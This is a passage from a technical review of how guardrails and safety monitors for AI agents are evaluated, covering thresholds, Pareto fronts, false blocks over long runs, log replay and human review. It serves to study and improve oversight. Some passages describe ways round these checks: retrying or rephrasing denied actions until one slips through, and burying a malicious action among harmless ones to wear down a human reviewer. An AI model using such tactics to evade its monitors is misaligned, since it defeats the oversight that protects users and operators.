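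Access to token probabilities is also a problem. Villuri and colleagues say they tested only open models because leading commercial models don't expose their logits. *Auditing the Judge* mentions a commercial service that returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. If "unsafe" isn't among them, the customer learns only that its probability was low.

### When nearly every score is 0 or 1

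Some guardrails write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested one that screens an assistant's answers about text and images. The probability of its verdict was at 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. When Na limited false positives to 1%, the guardrail kept about a tenth of its recall.

A simple case shows why this happens. Suppose a guardrail gives a score of exactly 1 to 80% of unsafe actions and 5% of safe ones, and 0 to everything else. No threshold gives a false-block rate of 1%, except by blocking nothing. The operator could let a random four-fifths of the flagged actions through, which would reduce false blocks to 1% and detection to 16%. In general, if $d$ and $f$ are the detection and false-block rates at the only available setting, a lower limit $f^*$ leaves

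$$d^* = d \times \frac{f^*}{f}.$$

Keeping a tenth of the recall at a 1% limit is what this formula gives for a guardrail that starts with 10% false blocks.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, traced the extreme scores to the reasoning. They stopped a model after each token of its reasoning and measured how likely it was to answer "unsafe". For one harmless prompt, the probability rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. By the end, the verdict mostly repeats a conclusion already in the text. *Cherry-pick Override*, a 2026 study of judges, reached the same view after trying to use verdict probabilities to tell whether a judge had considered another answer.

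In tests by Chegini and colleagues, a fine-tuned safety classifier was more accurate with reasoning, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught only 13.8% of unsafe text with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without. On ToxicChat, its scores with reasoning were still better than chance at selecting which flagged prompts to keep. The default threshold gave 88.4% recall with 6.7% false positives. Randomly dropping flags until false positives fell to 1% would reduce recall to 13.2%, while using the scores gave 27.3%. On XSTest, a test for exaggerated caution, random dropping would leave 5.4% recall, but the classifier caught nothing at the 1% limit because some safe responses scored at least as high as every unsafe one.

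Reasoning can also help. On CovidQA, which tests whether answers are supported by a source, the model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers at a 1% false-positive rate with reasoning, and 26.6% without. Its default false-positive rate with reasoning was only 2.4%, so meeting the 1% limit required a much smaller reduction. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised the share caught to 79.2%, and is a practical remedy for a developer who can run the model both ways.

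Rounding can hide differences between extreme scores, so two probabilities may both print as 1.000 even though one is much closer to 1. The log-odds, $\log p_{\text{unsafe}} - \log p_{\text{safe}}$, separate such scores without changing their order. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) uses log-odds for models that check an agent's stored memories. With Gemma, however, the losing answer fell outside the 100 likeliest tokens in 84–99% of cases, and a check of the full vocabulary found that its median probability was one in ten billion. The paper therefore used Gemma's printed answer instead of tuning a threshold. Log-odds also can't help if the order of the extreme scores is mostly noise.

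A judge can also be asked to state its confidence from 0 to 100, which seems especially convenient when its token probabilities aren't visible. At a 1% false-positive rate, Chegini and colleagues found that QwQ-32B's stated confidence gave lower average recall than its token probabilities, at 10.0% versus 30.6% without reasoning and 15.5% versus 16.8% with it. On several test sets, stated confidence caught nothing, which they attribute to the model using only a few distinct numbers.

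### Other settings to vary

A developer can still change a judge's behavior through its instructions. Chegini and colleagues told models to answer "unsafe" only if they reached a stated level of certainty, which ranged from 60% to 99%. When QwQ-32B reasoned before answering, a 90% requirement raised its recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% at a 1% false-positive rate. The instruction therefore made the judge more lenient and also better at scoring unsafe content above safe content. Each wording needs a separate test, because a developer can't assume that "90% certain" produces any particular error rate.

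A single rating scale offers a few possible thresholds. In *CourtGuard* (2026), a judge rates a text's regulatory threat and practical threat from 1 to 3 each and adds the two ratings. A total of 2 or 3 is safe, 4 is borderline, and 5 or 6 is unsafe. These five possible totals allow only four thresholds between blocking everything and blocking nothing. An operator who needs a false-block rate between those of two thresholds has to choose randomly between them for each text.

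Voting can also turn verdicts into a score. Suppose a judge flags each unsafe action 70% of the time and each safe action 10% of the time, with independent errors on repeated calls. Three calls per action then give three settings:

| Block if | Detection rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one call flags the action | 97.3% | 27.1% |
| At least two do | 78.4% | 2.8% |
| All three do | 34.3% | 0.1% |

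Real judges tend to give the same verdict each time, which makes voting far less useful. When Na had the reasoning guardrail write its reasoning again, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% on images changed. Almost every vote would be unanimous, so the three settings would give nearly the same results. Votes from different models or differently worded prompts might disagree more often, but each extra call adds cost and delay.

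Changing the policy is a different problem because it can change which actions count as unsafe. A company that decides to allow political content needs a guardrail that ranks cases differently, and moving a threshold alone doesn't change the ranking. *FlexGuard* (2026) found that existing moderators became substantially worse when the required strictness changed, even with thresholds tuned for each strictness level or instructions describing that level. It proposes a model trained to give a calibrated risk score from 0 to 100.

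Developers can also set a guardrail's strictness during training. STEPSAFE is trained on recorded runs and receives a reward of 1 when it correctly lets the agent continue before there is any sign of danger. Gu and colleagues trained the more permissive version by raising that reward to 1.25 and leaving everything else unchanged. This version kept more utility than StepGuard (84.3% against 78.5%) at almost the same attack success rate. When Gu and colleagues repeated the default training with three random seeds, the standard deviations of utility and attack success were each less than one point, so the difference between the two versions is probably not due to random variation in training.

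Comparing the two versions also gives a rough measure of the trade-off. The permissive one lets through 4.8 percentage points more of the unsafe runs and flags 4.3 points fewer of the safe ones. If 1% of runs are unsafe, it is the better choice as long as letting an unsafe run through is less than about 89 times as bad as flagging a safe one. But each new setting requires another round of training, in this case 500 steps on two high-end processors, and a customer can't make the adjustment.

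### A threshold that leaves the safety figures unchanged

Adjusting a guardrail's numerical threshold doesn't always change the balance between safety and usefulness. NEXUS checks an agent's plan before any tool runs, and can allow it, block it, ask the user to confirm it or send it back for revision. It combines nine fixed rules, a scan of the tools' arguments for items such as passwords, and a learned risk score. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) varied the two thresholds on that score. The guardrail caught 94.2% of unsafe plans and stopped 4.0% of safe ones at every setting.

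The decision procedure explains most of this. Two critical rule violations always block the plan. With one, the learned score determines whether the guardrail blocks the plan or asks the user, and either one stops it. The score can stop a plan on its own only if no rule has fired. Hossain and colleagues say that the rules and the argument scan fire on every unsafe plan, but 6 of the 103 unsafe plans in the test got through, so this can't be quite right. Those six evidently had low risk scores as well.

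The learned score raised the share of test plans with the right response from 36.7% to 64.1% by correctly moving 35 of the 128 plans from "confirm" to "block". That could spare users many pointless questions. But if referring a plan to a person counts as stopping it, the thresholds give NEXUS only one operating point.

Removing components can change the safety figures. Without the rules, the argument scan and the learned score together caught 56.3% of unsafe plans and stopped none of the safe ones. The rules alone caught 94.2% of unsafe plans and stopped 4.0% of safe ones, the same as the full system. A developer could offer the first combination as a lenient version and the rules alone as a strict one, although the test had only 25 safe plans, so the 4.0% is a single plan.

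### Dominance and the Pareto front

Once each guardrail has been tested at one or more settings, a researcher can compare them without deciding how to weigh misses against false blocks. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates. A buyer who cares only about those measures can ignore every option outside the front.

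Lin and colleagues plotted such a front for DreamGuard and seven alternatives, using 48 unsafe and 52 benign runs. With DreamGuard, 35 of the unsafe runs ended safely and the agent completed 47 of the benign tasks. With a guardrail called TS-Guard, the agent completed the same number of benign tasks but three fewer unsafe runs ended safely, so DreamGuard dominates it. DreamGuard also dominates the other five guardrails. With no guardrail, only 9 unsafe runs ended safely but the agent completed 49 benign tasks, so the front contains only DreamGuard and the unguarded agent.

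Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, give a fuller example with five increasingly strict sets of rules, called policy packs. They tested each pack in 45 runs without a language model. A program replayed recorded tool calls, inserted dangerous or invalid arguments into about a fifth of the eligible calls, and simulated faults such as timeouts.

| Pack | What it adds | Violations prevented | Benign calls blocked | Task success | Calls made per call needed |
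|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 3.77 |
| P1 | Checks on argument types | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 3.34 |
| P2 | Lists of allowed and denied tools | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 3.34 |
| P3 | Limits on arguments, rates and costs | 0.597 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 1.69 |
| P4 | Approvals and removal of secrets | 0.681 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 1.38 |

P0, P1 and P2 fall on the same point on a plot of violations prevented against task success, so the five packs give only three distinct options. None of these dominates another. P3 prevents about 60% of violations but reduces successful runs from 16 to 6. P4 prevents a further 8 percentage points but halves the successful runs to 3. Sigdel and Baral found neither difference between P3 and P4 statistically significant, so the true differences could easily be smaller.

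The front depends on which measures are plotted. P3 and P4 block the same share of benign calls, but P4 prevents more violations, so P4 dominates P3 on a plot of those two measures. That plot doesn't show the fall in task success from P3 to P4. Task success doesn't measure usefulness alone either, because Sigdel and Baral count a run as successful only if it stays within budget and has no policy violation. Simulated faults and bad arguments also made many runs fail even under P0, so P4's task success of 0.067 isn't the share of tasks that an ordinary user would get done.

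### Hypervolume and its reference point

Hypervolume reduces a whole front to one number. With two measures for which higher is better, the analyst chooses a reference point $r = (r_1, r_2)$ that is worse than the options of interest, and draws a rectangle from it to each option. The hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together, which *Dominance Move* (2017) defines for any number of measures. If option $i$ has safety $s_i$ and usefulness $u_i$, then

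$$HV = \text{area}\Big(\bigcup_i\, [r_1, s_i] \times [r_2, u_i]\Big).$$

For the policy packs, take violations prevented and task success, with a reference point of (0, 0). P3's rectangle is 0.597 wide and 0.133 high. P4 adds a strip that is 0.084 wide and 0.067 high. The total is

$$0.597 \times 0.133 + 0.084 \times 0.067 \approx 0.085.$$

P0, P1 and P2 have the highest task success, but they add nothing to the measure. This is only because the reference point is level with them on safety, which leaves their rectangles with no width and so no area.

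A common remedy, described in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), is to place the reference point slightly beyond the worst values on the front, by a tenth of the range on each measure. For the policy packs, this gives about (−0.068, 0.038). Now suppose that one vendor offers P2 and P3, and another offers P3 and P4:

| Reference point | Hypervolume of P2 and P3 | Hypervolume of P3 and P4 |
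|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.079 | 0.085 |
| (−0.068, 0.038) | 0.078 | 0.066 |

The ranking reverses although the packs are the same. The 2020 critical review *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* gives another example, in which moving the reference point changes the scores of two sets from 11 and 19 to 96 and 94. A distant reference point favors extreme options, as *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2020) notes, while a close one gives more weight to those in the middle. The rule of a tenth doesn't remove the problem, because testing one more extreme option can move the reference point for every set.

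If the two measures are the detection rate and the share of safe actions allowed, and the reference point is (0, 0), the hypervolume of all a guardrail's thresholds is the area under its stepped ROC curve. Hypervolume then has the same weakness as AUC, because it gives most of its weight to settings that few people would use. It is more useful for tracking one system during development, with a fixed reference point, than for choosing between products.

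### How a front can mislead

Most Pareto fronts in papers on agent guardrails have one point per method. Zheng and colleagues report 1.2% attack success and 90.7% utility for StepGuard on AgentDojo, and 9.3% and 66.7% on AgentDyn. Both environments were tested with the same StepGuard setting, so the results give little evidence of how a stricter or looser version would perform.

A front built from one point per method can include an inferior method. The bell-curve guardrails A and B are both on the front because neither dominates the other at its developer's threshold, but A catches more than B at every false-block rate. When ROC curves cross, the front can also leave out a good method, because one that looks dominated at its published setting may be the best at another.

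A claim to surpass the Pareto frontier can only refer to the frontier formed by the other defenses at the settings tested. *SafeMCP* (2026), which presents a defense for agents that use tools, makes this claim, but a stricter version of one of the other defenses might match its results.

Many plots join the points with straight lines, which suggests options that nobody tested. For example, the point halfway between P2 and P3 represents 30% of violations prevented and a task success of 0.24. An operator could reach it on average by applying P3 to a random half of the runs and leaving the other half unprotected. A real policy pack of intermediate strictness could do better or worse. A stepped line is safer, since it covers only combinations that some tested option matches or beats.

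When random mixing is acceptable, a mix of two guardrails can outperform a third that is on the front. In the main results of Gu and colleagues, no single guardrail dominates AgentDoG. But randomly assigning about 86% of runs to ShieldAgent and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol would flag the same share of safe runs as AgentDoG and lower attack success from 8.2% to about 6.5%. This is why AgentDoG was never the best choice, whatever the relative weight given to successful attacks and flagged safe runs.

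Trying many settings makes a front look better than it is. Suppose a developer tests 20 prompts that all have a true detection rate of 80%, each on a separate sample of 100 unsafe actions. By chance, the best measured rate will average about 87%. A front shows only the best results on both measures, so the exaggeration grows with the number of settings tried. A developer can correct for this by choosing the settings on one set of cases and plotting their results on another.

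The plot may also lack a measure that matters to the buyer, such as delay or price. On a test of 200 difficult plans, Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.956 and NEXUS had 0.881. GPT-4o dominates on F1 alone, but it took about 1,200 milliseconds per decision and NEXUS took about 0.2, so both are on the front when speed is included. In Na's comparison, the reasoning guardrail took about 10 seconds per verdict and a smaller one without reasoning took 68 milliseconds. On assistants' answers, the smaller guardrail also had a slightly higher F1 (77.3 against 76.6), so it dominates on both measures. On users' requests, the reasoning guardrail had the higher F1 (78.7 against 75.9), so the choice depends on how long a user will wait.

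An extra measure can also separate options that were tied. P2 needs fewer repeated calls than P0 for the same safety and task success, so it dominates P0 once repeated calls are counted. More often, extra measures put dominated options back on the front. With five or six measures, nearly every guardrail is best at something, so being on the front does little to distinguish them.

Delay is hard to report well. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, a 2026 study of guardrails for robots, divides the average run time with the guardrail by the average without it, and reports this ratio alongside the miss and completion rates. A guardrail can lower the ratio simply by stopping most runs early. In Sigdel and Baral's test, the 95th-percentile delay fell from 14.7 milliseconds under P0 to 7.0 under P4, partly because P4 refused calls sooner. *$S^3$* (2026), which describes a multi-stage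 defense for agents, instead counts how often the guardrail runs per task, because elapsed time depends too much on the network and hardware. A buyer can multiply that count by the delay and price of a single check on their own system.

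## How do errors on single actions become failed tasks and completed harms?

A guardrail that wrongly blocks only one safe action in 250 can still cause tasks to fail. A coding agent may propose a hundred actions in a run, and a single block can end the run if the agent has no other way forward. The chance of missing an unsafe action can also grow over a run, because the agent can propose the action again after a denial. The shares of tasks finished and harms completed therefore depend not only on the guardrail's error rates, but also on the length of the runs, what happens after a block, and the agent itself.

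### At least one false block

Suppose a run contains $n$ safe actions that the guardrail reviews, and that it blocks each one with probability $f$, independently of the others. All of them get through with probability $(1-f)^n$, so the chance of at least one false block is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

Anthropic reports false-block rates of 0.4% and 8.5% for two configurations of auto mode's classifier. The formula gives:

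| Safe actions reviewed | Chance of a false block at 0.4% | Chance of a false block at 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9% | 58.9% |
| 50 | 18.2% | 98.8% |
| 100 | 33.0% | 99.99% |
| 300 | 70.0% | nearly 100% |

The false-block rate would have to be about 0.05% to keep the chance of at least one false block over 100 actions at 5%. A developer would need nearly 60,000 safe actions to measure a rate that low, by the rule of thumb that measuring an error rate takes 30 observed errors.

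The $n$ in the formula has to count the same kind of actions that the rate is measured over. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate their internal use of Auto-review with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The seven denials are 0.97% of reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions. The formula therefore gives a 62% chance of at least one denial over 100 reviewed actions, but a 7% chance over 100 actions of any kind.

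Real runs rarely satisfy the independence assumption. A guardrail that wrongly blocks a deployment script will probably block it again, so false blocks cluster in certain projects. With a 0.4% false-block rate and 100 reviewed actions per run, the share of runs with a false block could be anywhere from 0.4%, if the guardrail blocked every action in a few runs and nothing elsewhere, to 40%, if no run had more than one. The average number of false blocks per run is $nf$, or 0.4, in either case, because averages add up whether or not the events are independent.

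The chance that a run has at least one false block also depends on how much run lengths vary. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per reviewed action, the chance is 33% if every run has 100 reviewed actions. If half the runs have 10 and half have 190, the average is still 100, but the chance falls to about 29%.

A developer with logs of whole runs can avoid these assumptions by counting the affected runs. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that a team at Gusto, a payroll company, found a denial in roughly 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026. At a 0.4% false-block rate, the formula gives 10% for sessions with about 26 reviewed actions. But Gusto's 10% includes justified denials, so it doesn't confirm the 0.4% rate.

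### What follows a block

A false block costs little if the agent finds another route and a great deal if it ends a six-hour job. Let $u$ be the share of tasks that the agent completes without a guardrail, and let $r$ be the chance that it recovers from a false block. Each reviewed action then ends the run with probability $f(1-r)$, and the completion rate is roughly

$$u\,\big(1-f(1-r)\big)^n.$$

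In the illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, the agent continued by a safer path after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Suppose that an agent completes 80% of its tasks without a guardrail, and that each run has 100 reviewed actions. The same false-block rates then give very different completion figures:

| What follows a false block | Completion at 0.4% | Completion at 8.5% |
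|---|---|---|
| The run ends | 54% | 0.01% |
| The agent recovers four times in seven, and otherwise the run ends | 67% | 2% |
| A user is available and approves the action | 80%, with 0.4 questions per run | 80%, with 8.5 questions per run |

The recovery rate is a guess when applied to false blocks, because some of the seven denials were presumably correct, and an agent may find it easier to replace a reckless action than a sensible one. The last row also assumes that somebody is there to answer. If a job is left running overnight, a question stops it at least until morning.

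Benchmarks differ in what happens after a guardrail blocks an action. *OSGuard* gives the agent at most two chances to revise the action, then ends the run and counts it as a failure. *GuardianAgentBench* permanently blocks the tool call once the retries run out and sends a person the full history of the exchange. In the AgentHarm tests of *SafeMCP*, one action flagged as unsafe ends the workflow. A guardrail that gives the same verdicts could therefore get a different completion figure under each rule.

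### Repeated attempts and harms in several steps

Retries help the agent finish legitimate work, but they also give an unsafe action more chances to get through. If the guardrail misses an unsafe action with probability $m$ and the agent proposes it $k$ times, the chance that it runs at least once is

$$1-(1-m)^k,$$

again assuming independent errors. With a miss rate of 20% and three attempts, this is 49%. Against a fixed rule, the agent would have to reword the command. The reason that comes with a denial can lead a well-meaning agent to a safer action, and it can also show a persistent one what to rephrase. Trębacz and colleagues monitor for attempts to game the reviewer and stop the run after repeated denials.

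Some harms take several steps, which gives the guardrail several chances to stop them. Lin and colleagues describe a leak in which an agent finds, moves and then shares a confidential file. If blocking any one of these steps prevents the leak, and the guardrail misses each with an independent probability of 20%, the leak succeeds only 0.8% of the time. If the agent gets three attempts at each step, that rises to 11.6%. But if the guardrail misses the steps because it doesn't recognize the plan, it will tend to miss all three together, and the leak will succeed close to 20% of the time even without retries.

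The retry limit is therefore a setting like the threshold, and changing it can alter both the completion and harm figures while the action-level error rates stay the same.

### Replaying recorded runs

Replaying a log takes the least work of any way to test a guardrail on whole runs. A researcher runs the agent once without interference, then applies each guardrail to the recorded run to see where it would have stepped in. Gu and colleagues tested STEPSAFE and its rivals this way. *SafeMCP* also used replay for most of the defenses it compared on ToolEmu, a set of 144 cases with simulated tools, and ran only its own method and one other live. It justifies this by noting that a guardrail that can only stop a run cuts the same recorded run short, so a replay shows what would have happened.

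*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out when that argument holds. In one example, a monitor gives four successive actions danger scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and a new gate would act on any score above 0.94. The log shows exactly what would happen under the gate up to the third action. If the gate then stops the run, an analyst only has to decide how to value a stopped run, for example as a failed task with no further harm.

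Evaluating even a stopping gate requires a log of when harm occurred. A gate that stops a run at the third action would prevent harm at the fourth but not at the second, so a log that records only that the run caused harm can't show whether the gate would have prevented it. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, leaving out the timing of harm raised the highest harm rate they had to allow for by up to 2.5 times.

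If the gate refuses the action and lets the agent try again, the log doesn't show what the agent would do next, because the recorded agent was never refused. The analyst can then only put bounds on the harm rate. Suppose a log has 1,000 runs, the new gate would refuse an action in 150 of them, and 30 of the other 850 caused harm. The harm rate under the gate could be anywhere from 3%, if all 150 ended safely, to 18%, if all 150 caused harm. A company with a limit of 5% couldn't tell from the log whether the gate meets it, and more runs of the same kind wouldn't help, because they wouldn't contain refusals either.

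Zhao and colleagues could not tell from a log of 7,200 runs in a shell-command sandbox whether either of two retry gates was acceptable. They then restored saved copies of the sandbox at the points where each gate would have refused an action, and let the agent continue from there. This predicted harm rates to within 1.5 percentage points of live tests and led to the same decision as the live tests on each gate. It used half as many agent calls as a live test that they sized afterward for the same decisions.

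Such replays are reliable only if everything except the guardrail stays the same, including the model, the tools and the users, and the agent doesn't act differently because it expects the guardrail. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about the gate, the replay mispredicted the live runs. A log made under a permissive gate can be replayed for a stricter stopping gate, but not the reverse, because a log made under a strict gate doesn't show what the agent would have done after the actions that the gate stopped.

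*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) tests a controller that can override a tool-using agent's choice of action. Its offline test scores choices at fixed decision points using stored outcomes. The paper acknowledges that this misses how repeated interventions change the rest of a run, so it also tests the controller on complete tasks. Products such as Codex and Claude Code normally let the agent continue after a denial, so an offline test can show how often they would step in but not how many tasks would get done.

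### The same agent without the guardrail

A live test measures the agent and the guardrail together, and agents fail many tasks even without a guardrail, so the guarded result can be misleading by itself. In *OSGuard*, the best guardrail, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, classified 79.9% of single actions correctly. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 safely completed 62.2% of 45 tasks both with that guardrail and without it.

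*OSGuard* compares runs of the same tasks with and without the guardrail. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe success, halted another unsafe run and halted one run that would have succeeded. Unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15. The agent could already do the tasks before the researchers added hazards, such as files it should leave alone, so lack of basic ability explains little of the result. The guardrail's accuracy on single actions was a poor guide to its effect on whole tasks because many of those actions were easier to judge. On actions taken from the hazardous tasks, no guardrail scored above 0.48 on macro-F1 (the average F1 over the three labels), compared with 0.80 for Gemini on the full set.

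Only three of the 45 outcomes changed, and two runs of an agent with no guardrail can differ by that much. *Agents' Last Doubt* measures this ordinary variation by including repeated runs of the unmodified agent in every comparison.

With an unguarded baseline, a simple calculation can separate the agent's failures from the guardrail's. If a false block always ends the task, and strikes tasks regardless of whether the agent would have finished them, completion should equal the unguarded rate times one minus the run-level false-block rate. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, a robot agent without a guardrail completed 61.87% of safe tasks. The calculation comes very close to the measured results:

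| Guardrail | False-block rate | Predicted completion | Measured completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, perception stage, text only | 2.68% | 60.2% | 59.20% |
| EMBGuard, planning stage, text only | 26.76% | 45.3% | 45.15% |
| EMBGuard, planning stage, with camera image | 18.12% | 50.7% | 50.67% |

With Llama Guard, the robot failed about 41% of safe tasks, but it would have failed 38% without the guardrail. A reader who saw only the 59.20% success rate might blame the guardrail for all the failures.

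When an agent is weak, task completion rates can also understate how well a guardrail works. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tested a guardrail that blocks a web agent's policy violations and makes the agent try again. The guardrail blocked 72% of the violating proposals, but the share of tasks completed without a violation rose only from 10.20% to 16.33%. The paper reports this as a 60% relative improvement. These percentages match 5 and 8 tasks out of 49, so the gain may be only three tasks.

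The agent's caution also affects the safety figure, because the attack success rate is measured over all attacks, including those the agent ignored. This can reverse a comparison between guardrails tested with different agents. Suppose one guardrail protects an agent that attempts 5% of the harmful actions attackers plant, and lets 40% of those attempts through. Another protects an agent that attempts 40% of them, and lets 10% of the attempts through. The attack success rates are 2% and 4%, so the first guardrail looks better even though it misses four times the share of harmful attempts.

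### A cost function for two components

Researchers who protect voice authentication against fake speech faced the same difficulty. A bank that identifies callers by voice may first use a countermeasure to reject synthetic or replayed speech, then a verification system to check whether the voice belongs to the account holder. The ASVspoof challenges of 2015 and 2017 ranked countermeasures without the verification system, using the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common.

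In *t-DCF*, Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018) judged this inadequate, mainly because a countermeasure with a lower equal error rate doesn't necessarily make the combined system more reliable, and because the threshold that makes the two error rates equal suits few banks, since nearly all callers are genuine. They add that attacks differ in importance, since missing a poor imitation does little damage if the verification system would reject it anyway. Similarly, a guardrail's miss is harmless if the agent was never going to carry out the attack.

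Their remedy, the tandem detection-cost function, extends NIST's detection-cost function to both components. In the simpler version by Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues (2020), in *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification*, it is

$$C = K_{\text{rej}}\,\pi_{\text{own}}\big[R_c + (1-R_c)R_v\big] + K_{\text{imp}}\,\pi_{\text{imp}}(1-R_c)I_v + K_{\text{spoof}}\,\pi_{\text{spoof}}\,A_c S_v.$$

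Each term covers one kind of caller. An account holder loses access if either component rejects the call, which the countermeasure does at rate $R_c$ and the verification system at rate $R_v$. An ordinary impostor, speaking in a natural voice, has to pass the countermeasure and then fool the verification system, which accepts such impostors at rate $I_v$. Fake speech has to fool both components, which accept it at rates $A_c$ and $S_v$. The evaluator sets five parameters in advance: the three costs $K$ and two of the caller shares $\pi$, since the three shares add up to 1. The 2018 version has six because it gives each component its own costs for the two errors.

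For a hypothetical bank, Kinnunen and colleagues set the cost of rejecting an account holder at 1 and of accepting an impostor or fake at 10. They rescored the ten best countermeasures from each challenge, each at its best threshold. Among the 2015 entries, system A had the lowest equal error rate, 1.57% against 2.55% for system B, but B had the lower tandem cost at every attack rate they tried. When 5% of calls were attacks, the cost was 0.406 with no countermeasure, 0.174 with A, 0.168 with B and 0.160 with a perfect countermeasure. Improving the countermeasure could not reduce the remaining 0.160, which comes entirely from the verification system. The new score changed some rankings, but the gap between A and B is small, and the same entry won the 2017 challenge on both measures.

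A similar function for agents could start from the unguarded agent. Let $b$ be the share of runs that come under attack, $u$ the unguarded completion rate, $F$ the share of otherwise successful runs that false blocks ruin, $a$ the share of attacked runs in which the agent attempts the harm, and $M$ the share of those in which the guardrail fails to prevent it. If a failed ordinary task costs 1 and a harm costs $k$, then

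$$C = (1-b)\big[1-u(1-F)\big] + k\,b\,a\,M.$$

Take a guardrail that ruins 5% of successful runs and fails to prevent 20% of attempted harms. Suppose that 1% of runs come under attack, a harm is as bad as 100 failed tasks, and the agent completes 80% of its tasks unaided. The cost per run is:

| | Agent attempts the harm in 25% of attacks | Agent attempts the harm in 1% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
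| No guardrail | 0.448 | 0.208 |
| This guardrail | 0.288 | 0.240 |
| Perfect guardrail | 0.198 | 0.198 |

The guardrail has the same error rates with both agents, but it is well worth having with the more easily fooled one and worse than no guardrail with the more resistant one. Kinnunen and colleagues found in 2020 that the same holds for speaker verification, where an imperfect countermeasure does more harm than good if attacks are rare enough.

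The tandem function multiplies the error rates of the two components, which is correct only if their errors are independent. Kinnunen and colleagues defend this assumption mainly on practical grounds, because it lets different teams measure the two components on different data. They also point out that the components do different jobs and usually have different designs and training data. The assumption is harder to justify when the agent and the guardrail are both language models. *OSGuard* suggests that the hazards that mislead the agent are also hard for the guardrail to recognize.

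*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested whether guardrails miss unsafe actions independently of each other, using 1,119 labeled agent actions. It measured how many independent layers a pair of guardrails is worth, where 2 means that their miss rates multiply. A set of fixed rules combined with one language-model judge was worth 1.86 to 2.09 layers. Pairs of judges were worth less, about 1.2 to 1.6 layers when referrals to a person counted as catches. At 1.4 layers, two judges that each miss 20% of unsafe actions would both miss about 10%, compared with 4% if they were independent. The tests did not include attackers who adapted to the guardrails, and such attackers might find inputs that defeat both layers.

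### The person who answers the questions

In that version of the test, Yang counts a referral to a person as a stop, which assumes that the person catches the danger. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, examines what happens if people get worse at catching dangers as they receive more referrals.

The study uses 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen to be hard, such as disguised delete commands and harmless commands that look alarming. Turan labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Three simulated reviewers then labeled the same actions, using a language model prompted to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. A guardrail's miss rate on actions like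 these therefore depends heavily on whose labels the test uses, though human reviewers might agree more or less than the simulated ones.

Turan scores a guardrail that either allows an action or refers it to a person, using these costs:

| Correct label | Allowed | Referred to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Block | 50 | 1 |

With these penalties, referring almost every action gave the lowest total penalty. For an action that is either safe or should be blocked, referring it always incurs a penalty of 1, while allowing it incurs an expected penalty of 50 times the probability that it should be blocked. Allowing it is therefore better only if that probability is below 2%, and the guardrail's scores were rarely that reliable on such hard cases. Turan acknowledges that a ratio milder than 50 to 1 would change this result.

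The cost table treats the hundredth referral as being as useful as the first. Turan's simulation drops that assumption by giving the reviewer a capacity $L$. After $\ell$ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

$$\max\big(0.2,\; 1-0.02\,\max(0,\,\ell-L)\big).$$

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is perfect for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of accuracy with each additional review, down to 20% after 65. An action counts as dangerous if its label is "needs approval" or "block".

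| Capacity | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the model, referring every action to the reviewer is always worse than referring about two-thirds, because routine referrals use up attention the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this. If the guardrail refers 88% of routine actions and the reviewer's capacity is 25, hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones gives it a 40% chance of approval. If the guardrail refers only 26% of routine actions, the attacker needs about 100 harmless ones to have any chance.

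No human took part in this work. The optimum below full referral follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this particular way, which Turan acknowledges and describes as a reason to run a study with people. The specific shares of 64% and 72% are not a sound basis for choosing settings.

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each session included one permission prompt altered to show a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan also assumes a decline, but the simulated reviewer starts at 100%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful than developers who were. If a guardrail refers 90% of unsafe actions to people who refuse 17% of those, it prevents only about 15% of unsafe actions.

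## Will a reported operating point hold on new cases?

The calculations so far took each guardrail's error rates as given, but a developer has to estimate them from a limited number of test cases, often the same ones used to choose the threshold. Customers then run the guardrail on different tasks, and the model that produces its scores may change within months. The guardrail's error rates in use can therefore be quite different from the reported ones.

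### Setting the threshold on separate cases

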